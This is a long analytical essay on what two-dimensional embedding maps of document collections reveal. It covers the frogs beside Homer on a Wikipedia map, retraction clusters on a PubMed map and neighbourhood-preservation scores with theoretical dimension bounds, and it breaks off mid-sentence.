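Between Homer and the Dutch frogs, the map has articles in several languages about the *Batrachomyomachia*. This ancient Greek comic poem, whose title means "Battle of Frogs and Mice", parodies the *Iliad*, with frogs and mice in place of the Greeks and Trojans.

Duderstadt and colleagues present the poem's position as a success for the layout, which placed it between the clusters for its two themes. They do not say that the poem is why the frogs are near Homer.

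The article's position may reflect the spelling of its title rather than the poem's theme. The title is Greek and contains *batrachos*, meaning frog. If BGE-M3 responds to Greek spelling, as they suspect, the title could draw the article towards frog genera. They don't report how similar the article's original vector is to those of its neighbours, so the map is the only evidence that it belongs between them. One could check editions of Wikipedia that translate the title into everyday words. If those articles lie in the same place, the theme becomes a better explanation than the spelling.

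In her notes on a later lecture by Duderstadt, byemarianne gives the poem a much larger role, repeating the explanation based on Greek-sounding names but then calling the poem "the cause of the semantic bridge pulling frogs toward Homer". Duderstadt's slides for a 2025 talk, *Explainable & Accessible AI*, suggest how this reading could have arisen. The question on one slide is "What are these frogs doing near Homer?" and the next question is "What is Batrachomyomachia?", so an audience could easily take the poem as the answer.

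The poem's presence on the map cannot explain the measured similarity between Homer and the frog *Hamptophryne*. In *Wikivecs*, Duderstadt distinguishes two ways for a neural network to compare texts. A cross-encoder takes two texts together and produces a score for the pair. A bi-encoder turns each text into a vector separately, and the score comes from the angle between the vectors. BGE-M3 is a bi-encoder, so the similarity depends only on the two articles being compared. Deleting every article about the poem from Wikipedia and embedding the rest again with the same model would give exactly the same similarity.

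The poem could have affected the model earlier, during training. If some of BGE-M3's training texts described the poem, they may have brought frogs and Homer a little closer in the embedding space. But such texts can only have been a tiny share of the 1.2 billion training pairs. They would also have linked Homer to frogs in general, so the ordinary article "Frog" would probably be close to Homer too, not just an obscure genus from the Amazon. Neither Duderstadt and colleagues nor byemarianne reports that comparison.

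### How the poem could still have moved the frogs

In the layout, however, every article can affect the positions of others. The similarity between Homer and *Hamptophryne* may not have brought their dots together directly, because springs join an article only to its nearest neighbours. Duderstadt set the number of neighbours at 64 for the Wikivecs map. If the BGE-M3 map used a similar number, versions of the Homer article in other languages could fill most of Homer's list, and other frogs could fill most of the list for *Hamptophryne*. The two articles might then have no spring between them, even though Homer's embedding is more similar to the frog's than to the *Iliad*'s.

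Articles about the poem could have closed this gap. If one of them has both Homer and some frogs among its 64 neighbours, its springs pull both groups towards it, and so towards each other. A handful of such articles might be enough if the frogs otherwise have springs only to other frogs, because nothing else would pull their cluster towards a particular place on the map. These links would also help to explain why frogs, rather than beetles or mosses, ended up beside Homer. byemarianne's "bridge" makes good sense as a claim about the layout.

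NOMAD's partition could block this route, because no spring crosses a cell border. The Wikivecs map divided 60 million articles into 128 cells, an average of about 470,000 per cell. If a border ran between Homer and the frogs, an article about the poem could have springs only to articles on its own side.

A direct test would be to remove the articles about the poem and lay out the map again. Distant clusters can move from one run to the next, so the test would need several runs with those articles and several without. If the frogs appeared beside Homer only in the runs with the articles, then the poem was what connected them. Neither account of the case includes such a test.

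### Discrepancies between the two accounts

The original paper and the later notes also differ on which vectors Duderstadt checked. In *Intro to Computational Semiotics Series*, byemarianne says she followed Duderstadt's lectures at Johns Hopkins University through recordings he shared online, so her version is second-hand.

| | Duderstadt and colleagues | byemarianne |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | BGE-M3 | not named for this check |
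| Vector size | not given in the text; BGE-M3 produces 1,024 numbers | 768 |
| Measure of similarity | not named in the text | cosine similarity |
| Articles on the map | 60 million | 61 million |
| Greek-looking names | a conjecture | the reason |
| The poem | lies between Homer and the Dutch frogs | the cause of the bridge |

The difference of a million articles is probably rounding, and the slides also give 61 million. The vector size matters more, because 768 matches Nomic Embed v2, not BGE-M3. Nomic Embed v2 is the model behind Duderstadt's other map of multilingual Wikipedia, so the two maps may have been mixed up. The slides would make that easy, because they follow the poem with a line about a physicist in Kharkov in 1943–1944, who matches an example from the Wikivecs paper. Wikimedia Enterprise also seems to have confused the two maps, since its article describes the Nomic Embed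 v2 vectors and then shows the BGE-M3 map as the result.

Until someone publishes a second comparison, it is safer to count only one check, made with BGE-M3. Duderstadt may also have repeated it with Nomic Embed v2 and got the same answer, but the Wikivecs paper discusses beetles, biblical manuscripts and Hungarian villages, not frogs. A matching result would help because a link that appears in two separately trained models is less likely to be a quirk of one of them.

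Another phrase in the notes could mislead. byemarianne calls the animal "the Greek frog", although *Hamptophryne* is South American.

### How far one comparison goes

The comparison provides a counterexample, which is enough to refute the assumption that BGE-M3 always places Homer closer to his own epics than to unrelated animals. It also shows that flattening did not create the link between Homer and this frog, since the order holds before flattening.

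But the comparison involves only three articles, and its result depends as much on the Iliad as on the frog. If one article in 10,000 were more similar to Homer than the Iliad is, a corpus of 60 million would contain 6,000 such articles. *Hamptophryne* might then be one of thousands of unrelated articles ranked above the Iliad, and the strange result would be the Iliad's distance from Homer. If only 70 articles ranked above the Iliad, most of them about Homer himself, the frog's presence among them would be much more surprising. The frog ranks above the Iliad in both cases, so we would need its rank among all of Homer's neighbours to tell them apart.

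It also matters how the researchers chose *Hamptophryne*, which they do not explain. Suppose the similarities of 1,000 frog articles to Homer followed a bell curve with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The most similar frog would typically reach about 0.50. If the Iliad's similarity were 0.48, only about four of the frogs would exceed it, so a frog picked at random would almost certainly be less similar to Homer than the Iliad is, even though the closest frog would be more similar. The result for *Hamptophryne* therefore cannot be generalized to the whole cluster, let alone to the Hungarian frogs, for which Duderstadt and colleagues report no comparison.

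Their text doesn't give the languages of the three articles either. Wikipedia has articles on Homer and the Iliad in many languages, each with its own vector. If the comparison used Dutch articles on Homer and the frog but an English one on the Iliad, the shared language could partly explain why the frog article was closer to Homer than the Iliad article was.

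## What else have such maps revealed, and was it about the model or the data?

The frogs beside Homer revealed something about the embedding model, because the odd similarity was already in BGE-M3's vectors. Most of the findings that researchers have followed up in detail are about the documents instead. The best known comes from the map of PubMed that Duderstadt and colleagues later used to test NOMAD Projection.

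### Retracted papers on the map of PubMed

In *The landscape of biomedical research* (2024), González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues mapped the abstracts of 20.7 million biomedical papers. They made the vectors with PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, and the layout with t-SNE. Then they highlighted 11,756 papers that PubMed listed as retracted, meaning that a journal had withdrawn them because of errors or fraud.

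About one in 1,760 papers on the whole map has been retracted. In an area on cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNA (short RNA molecules that regulate genes), the share was 4.2%, about 74 times as high. In one patch inside that area, journals had retracted 45 of 422 papers, or about 11%. These subjects are known targets of paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fraudulent papers to people who need publications.

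Journals sometimes add a notice to the abstract of a retracted paper, and these notices alone could have caused the clusters. González-Márquez and colleagues therefore left out 242 retracted papers whose abstracts contained words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn". Many of these did lie on a small island at the bottom of the map, together with retraction notices and corrections. The team had also removed 27,000 unfinished abstracts, because PubMedBERT gave abstracts that broke off without a final full stop similar vectors, whatever their subject, and they formed their own clusters.

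Since the map depends only on abstracts, the other 377 papers in the patch probably had abstracts much like those of the retracted ones. González-Márquez and colleagues inspected a random 25 of them. The titles were variations on "MicroRNA-X does Y by targeting Z in osteosarcoma" (a bone cancer), and the papers shared a structure and a style of figure. In 24 of the 25, authors listed a Chinese hospital as their affiliation, another feature common among paper-mill products.

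The hospital affiliations are weaker evidence of fraud than they seem, because honest papers on this subject would also have many authors at Chinese hospitals. In *The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA*, Lou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 153,943 papers on RNA that does not code for proteins, which includes microRNA. About 46% of them came from Chinese healthcare institutions.

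A better test came after the analysis, when the Retraction Watch database of retractions became public. It listed another 3,572 papers on the map that PubMed had not marked as retracted. Most of them lay in the areas that González-Márquez and colleagues had already identified as suspicious. A large map will have some dense patches of retractions by chance, but newly added retractions should not concentrate in those patches.

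The two lists of retractions aren't fully independent, though. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) points out that retractions arrive in waves within journals and special issues. If a publisher retracts many papers from one journal, some may be marked in PubMed and others only in Retraction Watch, and papers from one journal often cover similar subjects. Lou and colleagues found that 20 journals had published 14.4% of the RNA papers but 57.1% of the retracted ones. Clusters of retractions therefore partly reflect which journals have investigated their papers. *Oncotarget*, for example, had published 2,225 of the RNA papers. Readers had questioned 353 of them on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, and the journal had retracted 16.

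Lou and colleagues also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on retractions. They placed their RNA papers on the same map and examined a patch of 452, apparently in much the same spot, since 92% of the titles mention osteosarcoma. Nobody had retracted or publicly questioned 325 of these papers. An image-screening program flagged 124 of the 325 (38%) for suspected duplication within their figures. The map was made from abstracts alone, so the flagged figures are separate evidence of trouble in the patch. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the program flags ordinary papers, which Lou and colleagues don't report.

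Formulaic titles alone are a poor sign of fraud. Across the map's whole cancer region, 7,525 of the RNA papers had the most common stock title, and journals had retracted 7.3% of them, not much more than the 6.1% for all RNA papers in the region. In the osteosarcoma patch, journals had retracted 13.5% of the papers with that stock title. In another region, 6,330 papers shared a different stock title, and journals had retracted only three. A paper's position on the map evidently provides information beyond its title format.

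A program can also learn to recognise such papers without a map. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a text classifier on 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and the same number of papers they presumed genuine. The classifier flagged 9.87% of 2.6 million cancer papers. Bone cancer was one of the subjects overrepresented among the flagged papers, which is consistent with the osteosarcoma patch on the map. Scancar and colleagues treat flagging as a statistical screen and caution that it proves nothing about an individual paper. Lou and colleagues say the same about closeness on the map.

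The retraction clusters are therefore evidence about the corpus. Paper mills seem to write from templates, and PubMedBERT gives the resulting abstracts similar vectors. Sensitivity to wording is useful here because it reveals the text these papers share, though it would mislead the reader in the case of Homer and the frogs.

byemarianne describes a map of tweets by US senators that Duderstadt coloured by party. The tweets on immigration divided into a Republican side about "border security" and a Democratic side about "immigration detention". The label "border security" also appeared among the Democrats, on tweets commenting on Republican plans for a border wall. The colours and labels alone could not explain why it appeared there.

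Maps can also expose plain mistakes in a dataset. De Bodt and colleagues count the retraction clusters among the unexpected phenomena that maps have revealed, and they also mention duplicated samples and incorrect labels.

### Would another model have shown the same thing?

The most visible island on the PubMed map consists mainly of papers about COVID-19. It holds 59.3% of the 132,802 papers on the disease, although they come from many branches of medicine. The layout could have exaggerated this isolation, so González-Márquez and colleagues checked each paper's ten nearest neighbours in the original vectors. On average, 80.6% of a COVID paper's neighbours were also about COVID. The corresponding figures were 63.9% for HIV/AIDS and 57.9% for influenza.

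This shows that the isolation existed before flattening, but PubMedBERT could still have caused it. To check, the team repeated the count with TF-IDF, which uses no neural network and represents each abstract by the words it contains, giving rare words more weight. COVID still came first, with 76.2%, so the isolation is mostly a property of the papers. Some of it comes from terms such as "SARS-CoV-2", which the researchers had used to select the papers, but they found that these keywords were not the only source of similarity.

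On the map, neuroscience papers on cells and molecules tended to be older than those on behaviour and cognition, which suggested that the field had shifted. This idea is supported by the original vectors, where neuroscience papers have had fewer neighbours from physiology and pharmacology since the 1970s, and more from psychiatry, psychology and computation.

For some findings, the map mainly suggests which papers to count together. Women were first authors on 24.4% of surgery papers but 61.1% of those in a cluster on veterinary surgery. A program inferred the authors' gender from their first names. A different embedding model might change the cluster's edges, but it wouldn't change the inferred genders.

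*How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (Treny Ortega, 2026) compared ten embedding models, including PubMedBERT, on 500,000 papers from 26 disciplines. It used the original vectors, so the layout of a map could not affect the results. The models arranged the disciplines in similar ways. Within one discipline and period, however, two models agreed on average on only 8 of the 25 papers closest to a given paper. Some pairs of models also disagreed about which of two disciplines was more spread out.

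This need not undermine the retraction clusters. For a paper in a patch of 422, two models could choose completely different lists of 25 neighbours and still draw both lists entirely from the patch. A finding about a few individual articles, such as Homer and *Hamptophryne*, is much more likely to disappear with a different model.

### Rich men and money

On the map of AI-generated pictures, Elon Musk, Donald Trump and Jeff Bezos appear near images of money. This may be another finding about a model, since the vectors came from CLIP and the way CLIP learns could explain the closeness.

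CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and its contrastive training matches pictures with their captions, not with other pictures. If captions of photographs of Musk often mention his fortune, the text network may place those captions near captions about money. Training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its caption, so portraits of Musk and pictures of banknotes can end up close together even if no training picture showed both.

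A model trained only on images cannot learn this link from captions. A common training method takes two altered versions of the same picture, such as a crop and a recoloured copy, and adjusts the network until their vectors are similar. This connects a face with a banknote only if the two look alike or often appear in the same scene, which is why byemarianne expects the cluster of Musk and money to vanish with an image-only model.

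She may be right, but the pictures themselves could also explain the pattern. People can ask an image generator for Musk on a pile of cash, or for his face on a banknote. If the collection has many such pictures, an image-only model could also place him near money, and the pattern would be evidence about what people asked for. A few of these pictures could also link ordinary portraits to ordinary banknotes in the layout.

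The three men may be close to one another because they often appear in dark suits, in front of cameras or on stages. An image-only model might therefore still place them close together but put the money farther away.

To test the explanation based on captions, one could measure the cosine similarity between pictures of banknotes and portraits of Musk with no money in them, then do the same for equally famous men who are not known for their wealth. If Musk's portraits were closer to the banknotes than the other men's under CLIP, but not under an image-only model, captions would be the likely cause. byemarianne's account doesn't include measurements from the original vectors or results from a second model, so the association with wealth is a plausible hypothesis about CLIP.

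### Usernames in the training text

Other maps have revealed what was in a model's training data. AI Weirdness' *Welcome to Word Vector Space* explores maps of single words, in which each word's vector reflects how people use that word in a large body of text. The post calls the method word2vec, after an early program, but the vectors behind its first map come from GloVe, a related method. Andrei Kashcha built the viewer, which shows the vectors in three dimensions.

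That first set of vectors came from Common Crawl, a collection of billions of web pages. The author had hoped to find clusters of common words with related meanings, but most of these words formed a haze near the centre. Most of the distinct clusters consisted of usernames or possibly hashtags, many of them right-wing or adult. Others contained misspellings such as "nyone" and "soomeone", or words run together, such as "knowBut". AI Weirdness suggests that bots probably posted much of the web text the program learned from.

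Vectors trained on Wikipedia produced a different map, with clusters of Latin names for birds and molluscs, and of places in Poland, Iran and Nepal. American cities and states appeared among golfers, baseball players and basketball teams, perhaps because Wikipedia's articles about sport mention these places so often.

Since the clusters changed with the training text, the grouping of usernames probably came from Common Crawl and not from the layout. The comparison isn't controlled, because the post doesn't establish that the two sets of vectors had the same settings and number of words. But a layout algorithm would be unlikely to group usernames whose vectors weren't already close together.

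With word vectors, the corpus on the map and the training data are hard to separate, because the points are the vocabulary of the training text. By contrast, a map of Wikipedia made with BGE-M3 shows articles, not the model's training pairs, so a strange cluster is at most indirect evidence about the training data.

One cluster in the Wikipedia word vectors is unexplained. It includes "ryryryryryry", "winair", "monechma" and "manxamba", whose listed related words include "nephrotoxicity" and "bellbottoms". AI Weirdness suggests the cluster may be an artefact. These strings may have been too rare in the training text to get meaningful positions. Counting how often they occur there would test this.

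### Looking for missing articles on Wikipedia

All these finds began when somebody noticed a pattern. In *Wikivecs*, Duderstadt also searched for patterns automatically, by looking for places on the map where only one of the English and Russian Wikipedias has articles.

Duderstadt trained a decision tree to guess an article's language from its two map coordinates. The tree cuts the map with a vertical or horizontal line, chosen to make the mix of languages on each side as uneven as possible, then cuts each part in the same way until every article is in a small rectangle. He allowed up to 24 successive cuts and required at least ten articles in each rectangle. He chose 24 because, with more cuts, the tree's accuracy on the fifth of the articles that he had held back from training fell behind its accuracy on the rest.

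He treated each rectangle as a cluster and measured its mix of languages by the entropy

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where p is the share of English articles. An even mix has an entropy of 1 bit, a mix of nine to one has 0.47 bits, and a single language has 0 bits. Nearly 3,000 clusters had 0 bits.

Some of these single-language clusters would exist even if language had no effect on an article's position. English Wikipedia has more than three times as many articles as Russian Wikipedia. If the two mixed at random, a rectangle of ten articles would be entirely English at least 6% of the time, and the tree is designed to find such rectangles. Only a much larger cluster, such as one with hundreds of articles, would need an explanation other than chance.

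Duderstadt checked ten articles in each of three randomly chosen clusters and ten more in a region of Russian scientists that he had found by eye.

| Cluster | Language on the map | Articles checked | Exist in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian scientists | Russian | 10 | 1 |
| Beetles | English | 10 | 1 |
| Hungarian villages | English | 10 | 0 |
| Biblical codices | English | 10 | 6 |

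The six codices are the total that he gives, although his list marks only five of them as having a Russian article.

He concluded that the beetles and the villages were real gaps in Russian Wikipedia. The articles are missing, but Russian Wikipedia is less than a third the size of the English one, so fewer than a third of English articles can have a Russian counterpart. Ten random English articles would have at most about three counterparts on average, and one or none at least 10% of the time. The ten beetle articles are therefore hard to distinguish from a random sample. The villages are a slightly stronger case. The Russian scientists are the most convincing, because English Wikipedia is large enough to cover every subject in the Russian one but had an article on only one of the ten.

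By the same standard, Russian Wikipedia covers the biblical codices unusually well, yet its articles on them lie outside the English cluster. This could be because the tree draws straight borders to separate languages, and one may run between English and Russian codex articles that are right next to each other.

If the Russian articles are far away, either the layout or the embedding model separated them. NOMAD may have put the two versions of an article in different cells, with no springs between them, even though their vectors were similar. Or Nomic Embed v2 may have given them quite different vectors, because of the language or because the two articles begin differently. Duderstadt's data include both the coordinates and the original vectors. The coordinates would show whether the Russian articles are far away, and comparing their vectors with those of the English versions would help to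 decide whether the layout or the model separated them.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in two other clusters. The beetle *Amara alpina* has a Russian article, and the scientist Alexander Razborov has an English one, but the map places neither article with its counterpart. These examples don't show how often the map separates translations in general, because Duderstadt looked only where the languages were already apart.

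He says the main obstacle to a larger study is checking articles by hand. But Wikipedia already links the versions of an article in different languages, so a program could measure the distance between every English article and its Russian counterpart. The same links would identify missing articles without a map. The map helps by grouping the missing articles by theme, so an editor sees a neglected subject instead of a list of several million titles.

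Two of the three random clusters passed Duderstadt's check. With a sample this small, the share of real gaps among the nearly 3,000 could be anywhere from about 10% to 99%. Duderstadt wrote that the codex cluster may not be a gap, but Wikimedia Enterprise lists biblical codices among the "content silos" that his team discovered.

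## How much of each document's neighbourhood can a flat map keep?

Many of the findings so far concern which documents lie close together or far apart, such as frogs beside Homer, or a beetle far from its Russian counterpart. The reliability of such details depends on how many of a document's nearest neighbours stay near it when the layout algorithm flattens the vectors. On the map of PubMed, about one in sixteen of them stay near.

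### Measures of what a map keeps

The usual score is neighbourhood preservation at k. For each document, one lists its k nearest neighbours in the original space and its k nearest on the map, then counts the documents that appear on both lists. The score is the average share over all n documents:

$$Q(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap M_k(i)|}{k}$$

Here N_k(i) is the list of document i's k nearest neighbours in the original space, and M_k(i) is the corresponding list on the map. Kury, Kobak and Damrich (2025) call this quantity k-nearest-neighbour recall in *DREAMS*. A perfect map scores 1, and a random layout scores k/(n−1) on average.

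A false neighbour is among a document's k nearest on the map but not in the original space, and a missing neighbour is the reverse. Both lists have k entries, so a document always has as many false neighbours as missing ones. The score ignores how bad a mistake is. With k = 10, putting the 11th nearest document in tenth place on the map lowers the score as much as putting the 11-millionth there.

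Trustworthiness takes the size of the mistake into account. It penalises each false neighbour by how far down the original list it was:

$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in F_k(i)}\big(r(i,j)-k\big)$$

F_k(i) is the set of document i's false neighbours, and r(i,j) is document j's rank by original distance from i. The factor in front makes the worst possible score 0. Continuity applies the same formula to missing neighbours, using their ranks by distance on the map. Splitting a cluster in two lowers continuity, and placing two unrelated clusters on top of each other lowers trustworthiness.

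On a large collection, these two scores can stay very close to 1 even when the map preserves few neighbours. Suppose that on a map of 20.7 million papers, each paper's ten nearest neighbours all ranked around 10,000th in closeness to it in the original space. Neighbourhood preservation would be 0, but trustworthiness would be 0.9995.

Random triplet accuracy measures how well a map preserves the broad arrangement of the documents. It is the share of randomly chosen sets of three documents whose three pairwise distances rank in the same order on the map as in the original space. Three distances have six possible orders, so a random layout gets one triplet in six right. Three random documents from a large collection are almost never related, so the score reflects the whole map rather than neighbourhoods. The correlation between original distances and map distances also measures the broad arrangement.

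### The scores for PubMed

González-Márquez and colleagues used openTSNE to map 20.7 million abstracts, and their map scored 6.2% at k = 10. Duderstadt and colleagues laid out the same vectors with NOMAD Projection and got 6.1%, plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. On average, about 0.6 of a paper's ten nearest neighbours stay among its ten nearest on either map.

This is roughly 128,000 times what a random layout would achieve, because ten papers are one two-millionth of the collection. It is still very little for reading individual pairs. Of the ten dots closest to a paper, nine or ten are usually false neighbours. If every true neighbour had the same independent chance of being kept, about half of all papers would keep none.

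The loss is more striking because the layout algorithm pulled these same neighbours towards each other. González-Márquez and colleagues built the map from a graph that linked each paper to about ten others, and those links included nearly every pair that the score counts. The attraction may well have brought linked papers into the same area, but dozens or hundreds of other papers ended up between them.

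Duderstadt and colleagues give no such score for their map of Wikipedia, which they judged by zooming in and reading titles. The PubMed score can't be applied to this map, which has three times as many documents, in many languages, and uses vectors from a different model. But there is no reason to expect a much better score, because scores tend to fall as collections grow.

| Collection | Size | t-SNE, k = 10 | UMAP, k = 10 |
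|---|---|---|---|
| Simple English Wikipedia | 485,900 paragraphs | 26% | 8% |
| Sample of PubMed | 1 million abstracts | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| PubMed | 20.7 million abstracts | 6.2% | not reported |

The figures for Simple English Wikipedia come from de Bodt and colleagues, and the rest come from González-Márquez and colleagues. *A Large Language Model–Powered Map of Metabolomics Research* applies the PubMed team's embedding model to a much narrower set of abstracts and reports a recall of 33% for t-SNE and 14% for UMAP.

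The share of neighbours a map keeps depends on more than the size of the dataset. De Bodt and colleagues also used t-SNE to map 3,450 human genomes, and it kept only 20% of the ten nearest neighbours, compared with 46% for 23,800 mouse brain cells. The first two components of a PCA held 5.8% of the variance for the genomes and 49.1% for the cells, so a two-dimensional map probably leaves out much more of the genomes' structure.

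### Is a list of ten too strict?

In a collection of 21 million papers, a paper's 10th and 200th nearest neighbours may be almost equally similar to it. The score counts the 10th as a neighbour but not the 200th, though another embedding model might reverse their order.

A neighbour can also fall out of the top ten and still land in the right small region. González-Márquez and colleagues offer some evidence that this happens. They gave a third of the papers one of 38 subject labels, based on words in the journals' titles, and predicted each paper's label from its ten nearest neighbours. The predictions were right 69.7% of the time in the original space, 62.6% on the map and 4.3% by chance. The map kept about nine-tenths of the advantage over chance even though nearly all of the neighbours had changed, so most of the false neighbours must come from the right field.

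The map preserved publication year less well. Guessing the year from a document's neighbours gave a root-mean-square error of 8.4 years in the original space and 10.2 on the map, compared with 12.4 by chance, so the map kept only a little over half of the original space's advantage over chance.

However, each label covers about 187,000 papers on average, so a paper can be in the right field but among the wrong topics. Readers mostly use such a map at a scale between the two tests, where a cluster holds hundreds or thousands of papers. For that scale, González-Márquez and colleagues rely on their own reading of clusters, which they found were each about one narrow topic. They recommend the map for exploring such topics, and search engines for finding the papers most similar to a given one.

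One can also raise k. A random layout then scores better too, so de Bodt and colleagues rescale the result to make chance 0 and perfection 1:

$$R(k)=\frac{(n-1)\,Q(k)-k}{n-1-k}$$

They averaged R over all neighbourhood sizes, giving more weight to the small ones. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, t-SNE averaged 0.21, below its score of 0.26 at k = 10. Larger neighbourhoods therefore do not generally improve t-SNE's score, although they may at some sizes. UMAP averaged 0.13, against 0.08 at k = 10, so judging it by ten neighbours alone understates how well it preserves neighbourhoods.

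A reader needs to know what share of a paper's ten nearest neighbours land nearby on the map, such as among the 1,000 nearest dots. Even the larger lists don't quite measure this share, which could be far higher than 6.2%. The PubMed team has published both the original vectors and the map coordinates, so anyone with enough computing power could calculate it.

### Six neighbours around a point

Some loss is unavoidable, whatever the algorithm. For example, a review paper on microRNA in six kinds of cancer might have six neighbours, one about each cancer, that are not neighbours of one another. A faithful map would place neighbours closer together than some distance r and all other pairs at least r apart, which is impossible for these seven papers in two dimensions.

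On the map, adjacent lines from the review to the six papers form six angles that add up to 360 degrees, so at least one angle is 60 degrees or less. The two papers on either side of that angle are no farther from each other than the more distant one is from the review. That distance is less than r, so the two papers are also less than r apart, and the map wrongly shows them as neighbours.

A flat map has room for five papers that are all within a distance r of the review but more than r from each other. If they are spaced evenly around the review at a distance of 0.9r, adjacent papers are 1.06r apart. Three dimensions have room for 12. In 768 dimensions there is room for at least 1,536, because two papers can go on each axis, one on either side of the review. At the same distance of 0.9r from the review, any two of these papers are at least 1.27r apart.

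Preserving neighbourhoods doesn't require a single distance r for the whole map, since a document's ten nearest neighbours can extend far in sparse areas and only a short way in dense ones. But a similar limit applies, because a document on the map can be among the ten nearest neighbours of at most 60 others. If we divide the plane around it into six wedges of 60 degrees, each wedge can hold at most ten documents that have the central one on their lists. The one farthest from the centre is closer to each of the others in its wedge than to the centre. If there were more than ten, it would have at least ten neighbours closer than the central document, which therefore couldn't be on its list.

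On a flat map, a point can be among the ten nearest neighbours of at most 60 others. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, a document can be among the ten nearest neighbours of far more, and such a document is called a hub. If a hub is among the ten nearest neighbours of 1,000 others, any flat map must lose at least 940 of these relations.

### How many dimensions would be enough?

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2026), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, generalise the case of the crowded centre. They start from a graph linking neighbouring documents and ask how many dimensions are needed to draw it faithfully. In the drawing, neighbours must be less than r apart and all other pairs at least αr apart, so a smaller α allows more error. With α = 1, one can recover the whole graph from the distances, while with α = 0.5, documents that aren't neighbours may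 be as close as 0.5r.

If a coin toss decides whether each pair of nodes in a graph are neighbours, almost all of the resulting graphs need a number of dimensions that grows with log n, where n is the number of nodes. The proof is a packing argument like the one for six neighbours.

In such a graph, nearly always, any two documents that are not neighbours have a neighbour in common. All points of the drawing must then lie within 2r of one another. Next, cover the drawing with small balls of radius αr/2. Two documents in the same ball are less than αr apart, so they must be neighbours, and everything in a ball is a group of mutual neighbours. But a random graph has no such group larger than about 2√n, which means that at least √n/2 balls are necessary. In a space of dimension d, at most (8/α)^d balls are enough to cover a region of this width. Hence

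$$d\;\geq\;\frac{\log(\sqrt{n}/2)}{\log(8/\alpha)}$$

Dimension here means the doubling dimension, the smallest whole number d such that 2^d balls of half the radius can always cover a ball. Covering a disc takes seven half-size discs, so a plane has a doubling dimension of 3. For 60 million documents and α = 1, there are at least 3,873 balls, while a plane can hold at most 8³ = 512. The lower bound on the dimension is 3.97, which rules out the plane. With α = 0.5, the bound drops to 2.98, too low to rule it out. The bound is more useful for showing how the required dimension grows than for finding the exact number of dimensions a given map needs.

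The requirement is much higher in ordinary Euclidean space with no blur, where Snoeck and colleagues show that almost all graphs need at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, or 4 million for a collection the size of Wikipedia.

### Real neighbour graphs are not random

That figure also shows how unusual an embedding model's neighbour graph is. If "neighbours" means articles closer than some fixed distance, the graph from BGE-M3's 1,024-dimensional vectors fits into 1,024 dimensions by construction, so it is one of the very few graphs that don't need millions of dimensions. Deciding by coin toss which articles are neighbours would also give each Wikipedia article about 30 million of them, while a map uses a few dozen.

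Snoeck and colleagues prove a separate theorem for graphs in which every document has the same small number of neighbours. For most such graphs, the dimension must still grow almost as fast as log n. With 60 million documents, 64 neighbours each and α = 1, their formula gives 3.4 dimensions, again slightly too many for a plane. But these graphs link documents at random, whereas articles about frogs have other articles about frogs as neighbours, and those are often neighbours of each other.

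Their theorem on clustered data goes some way towards this. It divides the documents into k clusters and links two documents with probability p if they share a cluster and with a lower probability q if they don't. With high probability, the dimension must be at least

$$\frac{(1-\xi)\log n+\xi\log(k/2c)}{\log(8/\alpha)},\qquad \xi=p-q+pq$$

where c is at least 1 and allows for clusters of unequal size. The number ξ measures how pronounced the clusters are. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, it is 0.89, so most of the weight moves from the number of documents to the number of clusters, but the log n term does not go away.

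It goes away when p = 1, meaning that all documents in a cluster are neighbours of one another. If α is at most 1, one can then draw each cluster as a single dot and only has to arrange the dots. The resulting map shows topics but no structure within them. This no longer works when α is greater than 1, which requires a visible gap between neighbours and non-neighbours. Two documents in one cluster usually have different neighbours outside it, so they can't share a dot, and the dimension must again grow with log n.

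Clusters therefore help much less than one might hope. However, the theorem doesn't closely describe a real map, because it assumes denser links than a real map has. Even if q were one in a thousand, an article among 60 million would have about 60,000 neighbours outside its own cluster. Within a cluster of 1,000 articles, a list of ten neighbours corresponds to a p of about 0.01, far from the favourable case.

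A more direct test would be to count the documents in a real collection's neighbour graph that have six or more neighbours that are not neighbours of each other. A drawing with a single distance r must fail at each of these documents. I expect many such documents in text collections, since a general article often borders on several specialised subjects, but none of these papers reports a count.

The theorems also apply only to perfect drawings. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what fraction of neighbourhoods a plane can keep, and what happens if the data lie near a smooth low-dimensional surface, where flattening might do little damage. So 6.2% is the score of two particular layouts, not a known maximum. De Bodt and colleagues note that the best achievable value of a quality score is usually unknown. The choice of algorithm matters, since t-SNE kept over four times as many neighbours as UMAP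 on the same million abstracts.

### Neighbourhoods or the overall arrangement

A map that keeps neighbourhoods well often preserves the distances between distant documents less accurately. De Bodt and colleagues measured both on each of their datasets, using the share of the ten nearest neighbours kept for neighbourhoods and the correlation of distances for the distances.

| Method | Wikipedia paragraphs: neighbours kept | Wikipedia paragraphs: distance correlation | Brain cells: neighbours kept | Brain cells: distance correlation |
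|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | 26% | 0.27 | 46% | 0.45 |
| UMAP | 8% | 0.23 | 25% | 0.53 |
| PCA | under 0.5% | 0.32 | 2% | 0.92 |
| Multidimensional scaling | under 0.5% | 0.63 | 4% | 0.88 |

The brain cells show a clear trade-off between keeping neighbourhoods and keeping larger-scale distances. PCA keeps the distances between the broad classes of cell but almost none of the neighbourhoods, t-SNE keeps far more of the neighbourhoods, and UMAP is in between. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP is worse than t-SNE at both. Multidimensional scaling has the highest correlation on those paragraphs, but its map was a fuzzy cloud without useful structure.

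The trade-off comes from what each method is designed to preserve. PCA never increases the distance between two points, so true neighbours stay close, but documents that differ from them only in the discarded directions also land nearby and push them down the nearest-neighbour ranking. In t-SNE, distant pairs have hardly any influence on the loss, so clusters can end up in almost any arrangement.

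Kury and colleagues combine the two. Their method, DREAMS, adds to the t-SNE loss a penalty for straying from the PCA map:

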